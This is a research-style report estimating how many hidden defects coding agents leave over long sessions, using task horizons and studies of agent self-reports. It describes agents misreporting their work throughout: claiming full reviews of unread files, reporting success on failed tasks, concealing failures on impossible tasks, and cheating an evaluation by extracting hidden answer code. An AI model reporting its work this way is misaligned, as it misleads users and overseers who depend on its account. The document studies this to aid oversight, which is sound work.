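# How undetected defects build up when coding agents work longer between human checks

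## What a long coding-agent session is, and what the human sees of it

A coding agent is a large language model that can use software tools to read files, edit code and run commands in response to a request in ordinary language. Developers use products such as Claude Code and Codex to fix bugs, add features, write tests and deploy programs. An agent can take dozens or hundreds of actions after a single request. When it stops, it writes a short account of the work, and a user who has not watched decides largely from that account whether to accept the result. The number of faults that go undetected depends on how often the agent introduces a fault, how often its account leaves the fault out, and how often a person looks at the work itself.

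### From the request to the decision to accept

A session starts with a prompt in which the user describes a goal, such as fixing a bug or adding a field to a form. The agent searches the existing code, makes edits, and runs builds and tests, often repeating these steps several times when a test fails. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 such sessions from open-source developers who had opted into logging. The agents usually read before they edited. More than 45% of their tool calls (single actions, such as opening or changing a file) were shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system.

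The user makes few of the detailed choices. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude Code, used automatic classifiers to analyze about 400,000 sessions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. When a fault comes from an execution decision, the user may never have seen the agent make it.

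A session ends with the agent's report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) defines a report as the agent's complete account of its work at a particular point in a conversation. The paper describes developers who hand off a task and read the report afterwards without having followed the individual actions, so the report becomes their main source on what changed and what the agent established. Another agent that resumes the work in a later session may also depend on it.

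The user then commits the code (adds it to the project's permanent history), asks for changes, or throws it away. In the sessions Baumann and colleagues studied, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%, where a turn is one prompt and everything the agent does in response. But users can only object to problems they notice. In the 41% of sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, users kept 65% of the lines it had produced, compared with 56% in sessions where the human and agent shared the writing. Either better code or less scrutiny would explain the difference.

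### A defect that passes every test

In one case that Yang and colleagues traced, an agent had to carry out a database migration, a change to the structure of a program's stored data. Tables needed to have the same indexes (structures that let a database find rows quickly) whether they were new, rebuilt or recovered. The agent made the changes and ran two tests that compared indexes. Both passed, and it reported "All tasks complete."

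When a table's primary or foreign key was already composite (made up of several columns), the routine exited before it reached the lines that ensured the indexes existed. Any indexes missing from such a table would have stayed missing, and the two passing tests did not rule this out. A missing index usually slows a database down without changing its query results, so ordinary use might not have exposed the fault for a long time. It was found later by reading the source code.

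Yang and colleagues drew this case from a collection of cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem. The collection gives examples of such defects, but it cannot be used to estimate how many went unchallenged.

### Steps, defects and overclaims

To count defects, this report divides agent work into *steps*. A step is one unit of work, such as an edit and its test. It is larger than a tool call, since even a small edit with one test takes at least two calls.

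A *defect* is a fault or missing requirement in the delivered work that the user would want fixed. Work can have a defect even when the code is sound. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a shared repository and reported "Done", but it had pushed to a different branch from the one the user's pull request tracked. This counts as a defect because the requested delivery had not happened. The *defect rate*, written *p*, is the chance that a step introduces a defect that remains after the agent's own testing. A bug that the agent introduces and repairs two minutes later does not count toward *p*.

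An *overclaim* is a report that presents work as done or sound without support from the agent's own records, which log what the agent read, ran and received back. An *honest miss* is a defect that those records give no sign of. For example, the agent does what it describes and the tests pass, but an input that nobody thought of still breaks the program. The database case was an overclaim because the code that the report described as complete contained the early exits. There is no evidence that the agent had noticed the problem when it wrote the report, but the definition does not require that it had.

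Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) made the same choice in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents to review sets of files containing planted defects, then compared each final response with the log of what the agent had opened. They counted an agent as overclaiming if it claimed a full review but had left a file unopened, regardless of its intent or the quality of the rest of its review. They distinguished agents that admitted the gap, agents that didn't mention it and agents that explicitly claimed full coverage, and classed the last two as misleading. Their data also include something close to honest misses, since agents that had opened every file still missed about a third of the planted defects. Some of those misses may have come from shallow reading, because a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as opened.

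The two research groups define overclaiming slightly differently. Smyth and colleagues count a response as an overclaim only if the agent's records contradict it. Yang and colleagues also count claims that go beyond what the records show. For example, an agent tested a plugin's start-up against a mock client, a stand-in for the real program, and assured the user that the plugin would start normally. When the user tried it, it hung. The test result was genuine, but it didn't show whether the plugin would start in the real program, and a faithful report would have added that this was unchecked. This report uses the wider definition, because users are misled just as effectively when the records merely fail to support an assurance as when they contradict it.

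The *overclaim rate*, *c*, is the chance that a report does not disclose an existing defect, whether through a false claim or an omission. Despite its name, it includes honest misses, since a user who reads only the report learns nothing about the defect in either case. The rate is per defect, but published figures often use another unit. For instance, Yang and colleagues counted reports when they found an unfaithful claim in 37% of the 435 they sampled. The difference between an overclaim and an honest miss matters when someone tries to find the defect. Comparing the report with the log can expose an overclaim, while finding an honest miss takes a new test or a person who examines the work.

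### Checkpoints and what they catch

A *checkpoint* is a point at which a human reads the report, inspects the work, or both. Typing "continue" without reading anything does not count. The *checking interval*, *k*, is the number of steps between checkpoints. In *summary-only oversight*, the human reads the report at each checkpoint but does not inspect the work.

The *catch rate* is the chance that a checkpoint exposes a given defect. Either the report discloses the defect, with chance 1 − *c*, or the report hides it and the human has to find it. Finding it takes an inspection, with chance *s*, and an inspection that succeeds, with chance *r*. So

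catch rate = (1 − *c*) + *c* × *s* × *r*.

If the report omits 80% of defects, the user inspects the work at half of the checkpoints, and an inspection finds 60% of the defects present, the catch rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.44. Under summary-only oversight, *s* is zero and the user catches only the defects the report discloses, so the catch rate falls to 1 − *c*, here 0.2. The formula also assumes that a user who reads about a defect takes it in, which is optimistic when the disclosure is in the last line of a long message.

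### Task horizon, running time and checking interval

People speak of "longer" agent sessions in three senses, and the figures for one say little about the others.

The *task horizon* is a measure of difficulty. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, estimates how long its test tasks take skilled professionals, mostly by timing them, and runs agents on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that this is not the length of time for which an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. A user also can't safely hand over every job shorter than eight hours to an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours, because some work is worth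 automating only when the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time (METR, 2026, in a note by one of the method's main authors). Horizons have been growing quickly, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

A long session may not contain a long task. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same reasoning, an agent that makes 300 unrelated small fixes has done 300 short tasks rather than one long task. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only in light of what came before.

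*Running time* is the clock time an agent spends working. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Baumann and colleagues, with data up to September 2026, put the same percentile at almost an hour. Anthropic also cited METR's estimate of a 50% horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, a model of the time. It warned that the figures are not directly comparable, because METR's estimate is based on how long the task would take a human.

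Users can shorten the checking interval without changing the model or the task. They seem to lengthen it as they gain experience, at least for routine approvals. Anthropic found that newer users automatically approved every Claude Code action in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so some of them were evidently watching. However, a user who interrupts is paying attention at that moment but may not have checked the previous fifty edits.

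Suppose an agent takes two hours to do a job that would take an expert eight, and the user checks on it every thirty minutes. If the work consists of 300 evenly spaced steps, *k*, the number of steps between checks, is 75. If a faster model does the same job in one hour, *k* doubles to 150, even though the user checks just as often and feels just as careful. We measure the interval in steps because defects accumulate with the amount of work done, and elapsed time is a poor measure of that.

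### The running example

Suppose a job has 300 steps and a defect rate of 1%. The expected number of defects is 300 × 0.01 = 3. The user practises summary-only oversight and reads one report at the end, so *k* is 300. Two agents are equally good at programming and differ only in their reports. If the first has an overclaim rate of 0.8, an average of 2.4 of the three expected defects stay hidden from the user. If the second has a rate of 0.2, an average of 0.6 stay hidden.

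These values are illustrative, and the next two sections compare them with measurements. Three hundred steps of at least two calls each make 600 or more calls on a single request, which is at the far end of what people now do interactively. Baumann and colleagues recorded about 2 million tool calls for 229,000 prompts, or roughly nine per prompt. Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions found an average of around ten actions per prompt, and sometimes more than 100. But Anthropic left out non-interactive use, where jobs run without a person at the keyboard, and described it as a substantial share of activity. One would expect to find sessions of this size among those jobs.

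If the job doubles to 600 steps and nothing else changes, the expected number of hidden defects also doubles, to 4.8 for the first agent and 1.2 for the second, so the first still has four times as many. But a longer job can also increase a defect's *exposure*, the number of steps it stays in the work before anyone catches it. A defect introduced at step 10 has 290 steps after it in the original job and 590 in the longer one, which gives the agent more opportunity to build on the fault. The defect rate may also rise late in a long job, or reports may become less reliable when there is more to report. Do hidden defects grow in proportion to the work delegated, or faster? If they grow faster, does an agent that conceals its defects become disproportionately harmful as jobs get longer?

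## How often the agent introduces a defect

Any estimate of hidden defects starts from the defect rate per step, *p*. Evaluators seldom count defects at each step. They record whether the agent succeeded at a whole task, so we have to estimate *p* from task success rates and then allow for defects that successful tasks may still contain.

### From one step to a whole session

Suppose every step has the same chance *p* of leaving a defect, and a defect at one step makes a defect at the next neither more nor less likely. One step is clean with chance 1 − *p*, two steps in a row with chance (1 − *p*)², and *n* steps with chance

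(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 1%, an agent has a 90% chance of completing 10 steps without leaving a defect, a 37% chance for 100 steps, and a 5% chance for the 300 steps of the running example. The chance drops below one half at step 69. Agents repair some of their mistakes, and *p* already excludes those.

The expected number of defects, *n* × *p*, is more robust than the chance of a clean session because it depends only on the average of *p*. Suppose an agent makes no defects in half of its sessions, where the jobs suit it, and has a *p* of 2% in the other half. The average is still 1%, so 300 steps still produce three defects on average. But about half of the sessions are clean, compared with one in twenty if *p* were 1% in every session, and the rest contain about six defects each. Estimating *p* from the share of clean sessions would give 0.23%, less than a quarter of its true average.

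Tests on tasks of different lengths give the formula rough support. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models on tasks of four lengths. One of them, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8% of the short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33%, but the model completed only 22.2%. The paper attributes such gaps to agents persisting in an early mistake. Across all ten models, however, average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, well above the 34% the formula predicts. Averaging over strong and weak models explains some of that difference. The formula's prediction was off by a factor of about 1.5 both times, too high for Qwen3 30B and too low for the ten-model average.

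### From a task horizon to an error rate

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a model that converts METR's task horizons into error rates. The model measures a task's length by the time a human would need, and assumes that an agent that hasn't yet failed has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task. This chance is called the *hazard rate*. Ord reasons that a long task consists of many subtasks, and the agent has to complete all of them.

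With a constant hazard, success halves each time the task grows by one 50% horizon, written *T*₅₀. An agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has one chance in four of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. For a task of human length *t*,

chance of success = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀), and hazard = ln 2 / *T*₅₀ ≈ 0.693 / *T*₅₀.

The horizon is the agent's half-life, in the same sense as for a radioactive atom. Ord drew half-life curves over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, which have one more adjustable parameter. Ord called the evidence suggestive and left a formal comparison to others.

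METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The hazard is then 0.693 / 12 = 0.058 per hour of human work. Converting this to a rate per step requires the number of steps the agent takes per hour of human work, which Ord's model does not include. If the running example's 300 steps make up a job that would take an expert eight hours, the agent takes 37.5 steps per hour, and the failure rate is 0.058 / 37.5 = 0.0015, or 0.15% per step. The chance of success over 300 steps is then 63%, which matches the half-life formula for an eight-hour task.

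The number of steps per hour is a guess, but a wrong guess matters little if the user counts steps the same way throughout. If the job really takes 600 steps, twice as many as guessed, the failure rate per step is halved and the expected number of failures stays the same. Mixing two counts makes the estimate wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. Someone who measured *p* over the eighty and applied it to the twenty would expect only a quarter of the defects.

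### A hazard that falls with task length

A constant hazard implies that the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord thought close enough given the noise. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 25 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. Both agents were less reliable on short tasks than a constant hazard implies. However, METR explains that it reads both horizons off a single curve with two parameters, so they are not independent measurements, and a change in performance at one end can shift the estimate at the other.

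In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, the usual next step up from a constant hazard in survival analysis:

chance of success = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ).

Here *s* sets the scale of the curve and κ sets its shape. A κ of 1 gives Ord's constant hazard. The hazard falls as *t* grows if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that Hamilton's estimates of κ cluster around 0.6 for AI agents, and that the value for humans is about 0.37. At 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the length of the task doubles. Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. Ord gave little weight to the fit alone, since a more flexible curve always fits at least as well.

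These are the chances of success that the curves give when all three share the same 50% horizon:

| Length of task | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | Agents (κ = 0.6) | Humans (κ = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

A falling hazard makes an agent better at very long tasks than Ord first supposed, and worse at short ones. The two predictions differ most at high reliability, where users most want reassurance. With a 12-hour horizon and a constant hazard, an agent should reach 99% reliability on tasks of about 10 minutes. With a κ of 0.6, it reaches 99% only on tasks of less than 40 seconds. The log-logistic curve that METR uses fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the Weibull's, and Ord concludes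 that horizons at this level are deeply uncertain. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them mislabelled or broken.

None of these curves can safely be extended down to a single step of a minute or two. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI systems hardly changes across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Under a constant hazard, a 30-minute task should have fifteen times the risk of a 2-minute task.

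The choice of curve matters much less for jobs close to the horizon in length. For an eight-hour job and a 12-hour horizon, the Weibull curve gives a 58% chance of success and the constant hazard gives 63%. Over 300 steps, the average failure rates are 0.18% and 0.15% per step. A user will therefore get a better estimate of *p* from jobs about as long as those they plan to delegate than from short trials.

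### Tasks differ in difficulty

METR's curve compares different tasks with one another and does not follow an agent through any of them. The falling hazard is therefore not evidence that an agent that has completed 200 steps without a mistake is less likely to make one at step 201, or that the user can worry less as a session goes on.

Suppose half of all tasks are hard for an agent, with a constant hazard of 1 per hour, and half are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.05 per hour. The agent succeeds at 37% of the hard one-hour tasks and 95% of the easy ones, or 66% overall. It fails nearly all the hard eight-hour tasks but still completes 67% of the easy ones. The hazard calculated from the combined results would be 0.42 per hour over the first hour and 0.06 per hour between the fourth and eighth hours, even though the hazard within each task is constant. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote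 to the 2025 essay.

METR's results show that tasks of equal length do differ this much. METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to the model's horizon, and failed every time on another third. METR normally runs each task six times. If the model had an independent 50% chance of success on each run, all six runs would have agreed on only 3% of those tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs agreed in 83% of cases over the whole data set, compared with about 60% expected from independent runs with the fitted success rates.

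Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a horizon curve alone cannot show whether the hazard rises or falls within a task. Whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for GPT-5, a log-logistic curve is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard, given a suitable spread of difficulty. Repeated runs can show which it is. If the hazard within each task is constant, two runs of a one-hour task involve as much risk as one run of a two-hour task of the same kind, so the chance that both short runs succeed should equal the chance that the long run does. If the hazard falls, the second hour of the long run is safer than the first, so the chance that both short runs succeed should be lower than the chance that the long run does.

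When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no model showed a clearly falling hazard. For five leading models in METR's older data set, pairs of runs succeeded together more often than a constant hazard allows, which points to a rising one. In the newer data set, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The test assumes that a long task is like a short task that continues for longer. The results may also have another explanation, which is that human time is a loose measure of difficulty. Telling these explanations apart would take experiments that run the same task at several lengths.

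Other evidence on whether the hazard rises or falls during a run is limited. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports a hazard that accelerates within a run, but it studied production decisions rather than code. Wang and colleagues had a language model trace 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the fault that caused the failure, and half of these faults occurred in the first 18% of the run. This result fits a falling hazard, but it also fits a constant one, because they recorded the earliest fault that led to the failure, and in a run with several faults the earliest tends to fall near the start. At a constant rate averaging four faults per run, the first would typically occur 17% of the way through.

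A constant *p* within a session is therefore a reasonable starting assumption, and the agent cannot be relied on to become more careful with time. Whether one defect leads to others is a separate question that needs evidence about code.

### Defects in work that passed

A task horizon reflects only the failures that a grader detects. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the measured horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated runs in which the model had cheated. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Unless someone notices the cheating, such a run counts as a success even though the model didn't do the work.

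Even when an agent passes the tests honestly, its code can contain faults. In a March 2026 study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 patches (proposed code changes) from AI agents. The agents used five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. An agent gets a problem description and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its change satisfies tests that it cannot see. The main analysis covers patches that had passed the tests. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave the main reason for any rejection.

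Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged (accepted into the code) years before. The maintainers did not know which patches were written by humans and which by agents. They accepted 68% of the human patches, and METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by that figure, so an agent with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' patches that had passed the tests.

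Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Untidy code counts as a defect here if the user would want it fixed, so a project maintainer will count more defects than someone writing a single-use script. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the comparison more lenient, but the agents had only one attempt and no feedback, which made it harsher. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the problems. The human fixes in the sample changed about 17 lines on average, so these defects turned up in work far shorter than a 300-step session.

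METR also estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant approval by the maintainers. If the hazard is constant, it is about six times as high under the maintainers' standard. METR considers the existence of a large gap its most robust finding about horizons, but the exact size is uncertain because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and the fitted curves extend beyond the data. OpenAI created the Verified version of the benchmark in 2024 because some of the original tests rejected correct fixes, but has since stopped using it.

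### A working value for the defect rate

Multiplying the 0.15% failure rate for Claude Opus 4.6 by six gives a *p* of about 0.9%, close to the 1% in the running example. The factor of six was found for an older model on small patches, and nobody has tested whether it holds for a newer model on long jobs. A smaller correction assumes that half of the 63% of eight-hour jobs expected to pass contain a defect. About 31% of jobs are then clean, which gives a *p* of 0.4%.

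Uncertainty in the horizon also makes *p* uncertain. Cotra reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which by the first method puts *p* between about 2% and 0.2%. The horizon is uncertain partly because few long tasks have reliable human times. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

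Ordinary work may also be much harder for agents than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google report for work inside the companies with METR-scale estimates for matching models, which Naam derived from another capability index. The METR-scale horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Multiplying the 0.15% by 33 instead of six gives a *p* of 5%, though newer, more capable models would lower this estimate.

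For a reader without measurements from their own projects, a reasonable default for *p* is 1% per step, with a plausible range of 0.2% to 5%. Over a 300-step job, that range gives 0.6 to 15 expected defects.

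## How often the agent's report hides a defect

Measuring the overclaim rate, *c*, requires finding defects without relying on the agent's report and counting only work that contains a defect. Most published rates of false reporting use a different denominator, such as all reports or all complaints, so they can't be used directly for *c*.

### Unfaithful claims in everyday reports

The most careful figures from ordinary work come from Yang and colleagues. They drew 500 sessions at random from the SWE-chat logs, took one report from each session that contained any, and compared its claims with the record of the work before it. One author labelled the reports and another checked the labels. They did not label a claim unfaithful just because there was no test. Of the 435 reports they kept, 162 (37.24%) had at least one unfaithful claim. Of those 162, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or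 more.

To see what such claims look like, they took 339 others that agents had admitted to after a user's challenge and sorted them into four overlapping categories.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent raised a query limit from 100 to 20,000 and promised the user all the results, but the page still asked for 100 |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending to-do files when the folder held ten |
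| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for a silent recording without isolating it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a health check of the previous version |

In nearly half of the claims in the first category, the agent said something was complete when a part was missing. In most of the rest, it said the code would work under conditions that the code did not handle, or it took an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked.

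One case shows the last of these. A user reported that a program was failing because its database tables were missing. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables, and assured the user that they would now exist before anything tried to read them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent reread the routine and found that it discarded every block of database commands because each block began with a comment. The agent had made the edit it described without confirming that the edit created any tables, though the user's restart was enough to show that it didn't.

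Sorting out a false claim takes time even when the user notices it. Across 286 cases, Yang and colleagues counted an average of 4.29 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent activity. The medians were three turns and 5.57 minutes, but a tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. These times exclude periods when the agent was waiting for the user, so they leave out the user's reading and thinking. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions.

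The 37% is a share of all reports, including reports on work with no defects. Suppose a report hides a defect whenever it makes an unfaithful claim, and only then. If every job had a defect, *c* would be 0.37. If only half of the jobs had one, *c* would be 0.74, because the same 37% of reports would all come from that half. Nobody knows how many of the 435 jobs were defective. The assumption doesn't always hold, either. The miscounted to-do files had all been created correctly, so that false claim hid no defect, and an honest miss hides a defect in a report that is entirely faithful to the record.

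Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. The agent reported its own work inaccurately in 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes they kept. This is a worse estimate of *c* than the 37%, because a report that successfully hides a defect draws no complaint. Developers caught most of the problems in these sessions. The agent corrected itself unprompted in only 3% of the episodes where the log showed how the problem was resolved.

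In the same data, episodes per user turn became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026. The share of episodes that involved inaccurate self-reporting rose, while the share that involved faulty code fell. The rise in self-reporting problems is not statistically significant within editor-based sessions or command-line sessions taken separately, so the data don't establish that agents' coding is improving faster than their reporting. Command-line sessions had more of these problems and became more common in the later months, which may account for part of the increase. The two studies also corroborate each other less than they seem to, because they are not fully independent. More than a quarter of the sessions Tang and colleagues searched come from SWE-chat, and Yang and colleagues built their categories from episodes that the earlier study had labelled.

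### Unfinished reviews that agents presented as complete

Researchers who plant defects in the work know what is wrong with it. Smyth and colleagues built a benchmark, OverclaimBench, from five file-review jobs. Three concern code: a security audit of a billing service, a review of cloud infrastructure, and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release. The other two concern documents. In one, the agent plans a software team's next few weeks from its backlog, and in the other it checks a collection of mathematical proofs. Each job has 100 to 519 files to cover and contains one to four serious planted defects, such as full card numbers stored in a database or a fraud alarm whose response someone has switched off.

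Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own command-line tools and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code, 20 times on each job. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. Nothing prevented the agents from finishing. The tools worked, and the files for each job fitted within the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of every proprietary model. The prompts also asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review, so an agent that didn't mention unread files hadn't fully answered the prompt.

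The agent left at least one file unopened in 774 runs (67.9%). It falsely claimed full coverage in 52.8% of those incomplete runs, did not mention the gap in 27.5%, and disclosed it in 19.6%. In total, 80.4% of the reports on incomplete reviews were misleading, with rates ranging from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. The type of misleading report also varied by model. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed full coverage in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs but did not mention the gap in 65.9%.

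In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one proof out of 240 and reported that it had read all of them in full. In another, GPT-5.6-terra opened 136 of 221 code files and wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but compiling a file does not involve reading it. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and acknowledged the unread ones, calling them "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

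The false claims mattered because the unread files contained defects. Smyth and colleagues scored every run on every planted defect in its job:

| Coverage and report | Planted defects | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent opened every file | 1,055 | 342 | 32.4% |
| Agent left files unopened and did not mention it | 650 | 273 | 42.0% |
| Agent left files unopened and claimed full coverage | 1,237 | 720 | 58.2% |
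| Agent left files unopened and disclosed it | 478 | 367 | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened everything. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed the most, but their users knew this. Most of the difference came from how much of the evidence the agents had read. They reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had seen all the evidence and 1.8% of the others. Agents could still misread evidence they had seen. Some models that certified a defective proof had restated its faulty step in the correct, familiar form, and then reported that they had checked the argument line by line.

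These counts allow a direct estimate of *c*. The delivered work here is the review, so each planted defect that an agent missed is a fault in that work. Agents missed 1,702 defects. Their reports gave some warning of incomplete coverage for 367 of these and none for the other 1,335, so *c* is 1,335 / 1,702, or about 0.78. This is our own calculation, and it favours the agents because it counts a general warning as disclosing every missed defect. In one release check, Claude Opus 5 disclosed that it had only searched, not fully read, about 120 of the less important files. Both defects it missed were in files it had read in full, so a user who followed up the warning would have looked in the wrong place.

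Splitting up the work did not make reports on incomplete reviews less likely to mislead. In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, which are extra copies of the model that the main agent can assign part of a job. With subagents, incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, and the share of planted defects that agents reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. But the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. That increase came mainly from the Claude models, since the GPT models were already above 90%. A user would still be better off with subagents, because misleading reports fell from 46% to about 30% of all runs. In the terms used here, delegation lowered the defect rate but did not lower *c*.

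Smyth and colleagues also found no effect of capability on misleading reports in either the Claude or the GPT family. Claude Fable 5 opened every file in 47% of its runs in the main experiment, compared with 25% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it misled users only slightly less often in incomplete runs (75%, compared with 83% for Sonnet). If that holds more widely, better models will leave fewer defects, but their reports will hide about the same proportion of them.

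It is uncertain how widely this result holds, because it comes from only five jobs. Smyth and colleagues designed them mostly by trial and error against Claude Opus, and made them large and scattered because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They warn against applying the rates to agent work in general. A language model classified the reports, although it gave the same verdict all eight times for 91% of the incomplete runs. Models that recognise a test may also behave better than usual, in which case the true rates are higher. The difference between reviewing and writing code probably matters too, because a programmer's half-finished feature often fails a test, while nothing fails when a reviewer skips a file.

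### Reports on tasks that failed

A second way to measure *c* is to collect failed tasks and count how often the agent reported success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, did this for two benchmarks in which a program checks the final state of the system, regardless of what the agent reported. The rate is per failed task rather than per defect, but it has the right denominator because it counts only tasks that failed.

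The AppWorld benchmark gives coding agents tasks in simulated personal apps, such as making a payment or editing a playlist. When an agent finishes, it records its own verdict of success or failure in a database. Advani examined 1,879 failed runs with a recorded verdict and found that the agent had recorded success in 1,425 of them (75.8%). The models are old (GPT-4o is among the newer ones), and the count leaves out runs that stopped without recording a verdict. A user would probably have noticed something wrong with those runs, so leaving them out makes hidden failures look more common.

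The other benchmark, tau2-bench, simulates customer service and was run on newer models. Agents falsely reported success in 45% of failures on airline tasks and 48% on retail tasks, but in only 3% on telecom tasks. Telecom was the only setting where the simulated customer could also check whether the problem was fixed. That may have discouraged false reports, but Advani could not rule out other differences because there was only one such setting. Across all three settings, the rate ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that an action must have worked instead of checking.

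In AppWorld, the false-success rate fell from 88% of failures on the easiest tasks to 70% on the hardest. This is thin evidence, but it gives no reason to assume that *c* rises with difficulty.

Other researchers make the task impossible and see whether the agent admits it. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) used obstacles such as broken tools and missing files. In one task, the share of runs in which the agent concealed the failure ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes coding tasks made impossible by, for example, a missing network connection. It classes 47% of responses from o3, an earlier reasoning model, as deceptive, and 17% of those from its successor, gpt-5-thinking.

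The lowest rates of misleading reports come from a test in which the failure was easy to see. Claude models summarized a coding session in which tests failed and features were missing. According to an Anthropic system card quoted by Digital Applied (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8. On OverclaimBench, however, Fable 5 misled in 75% of its incomplete runs.

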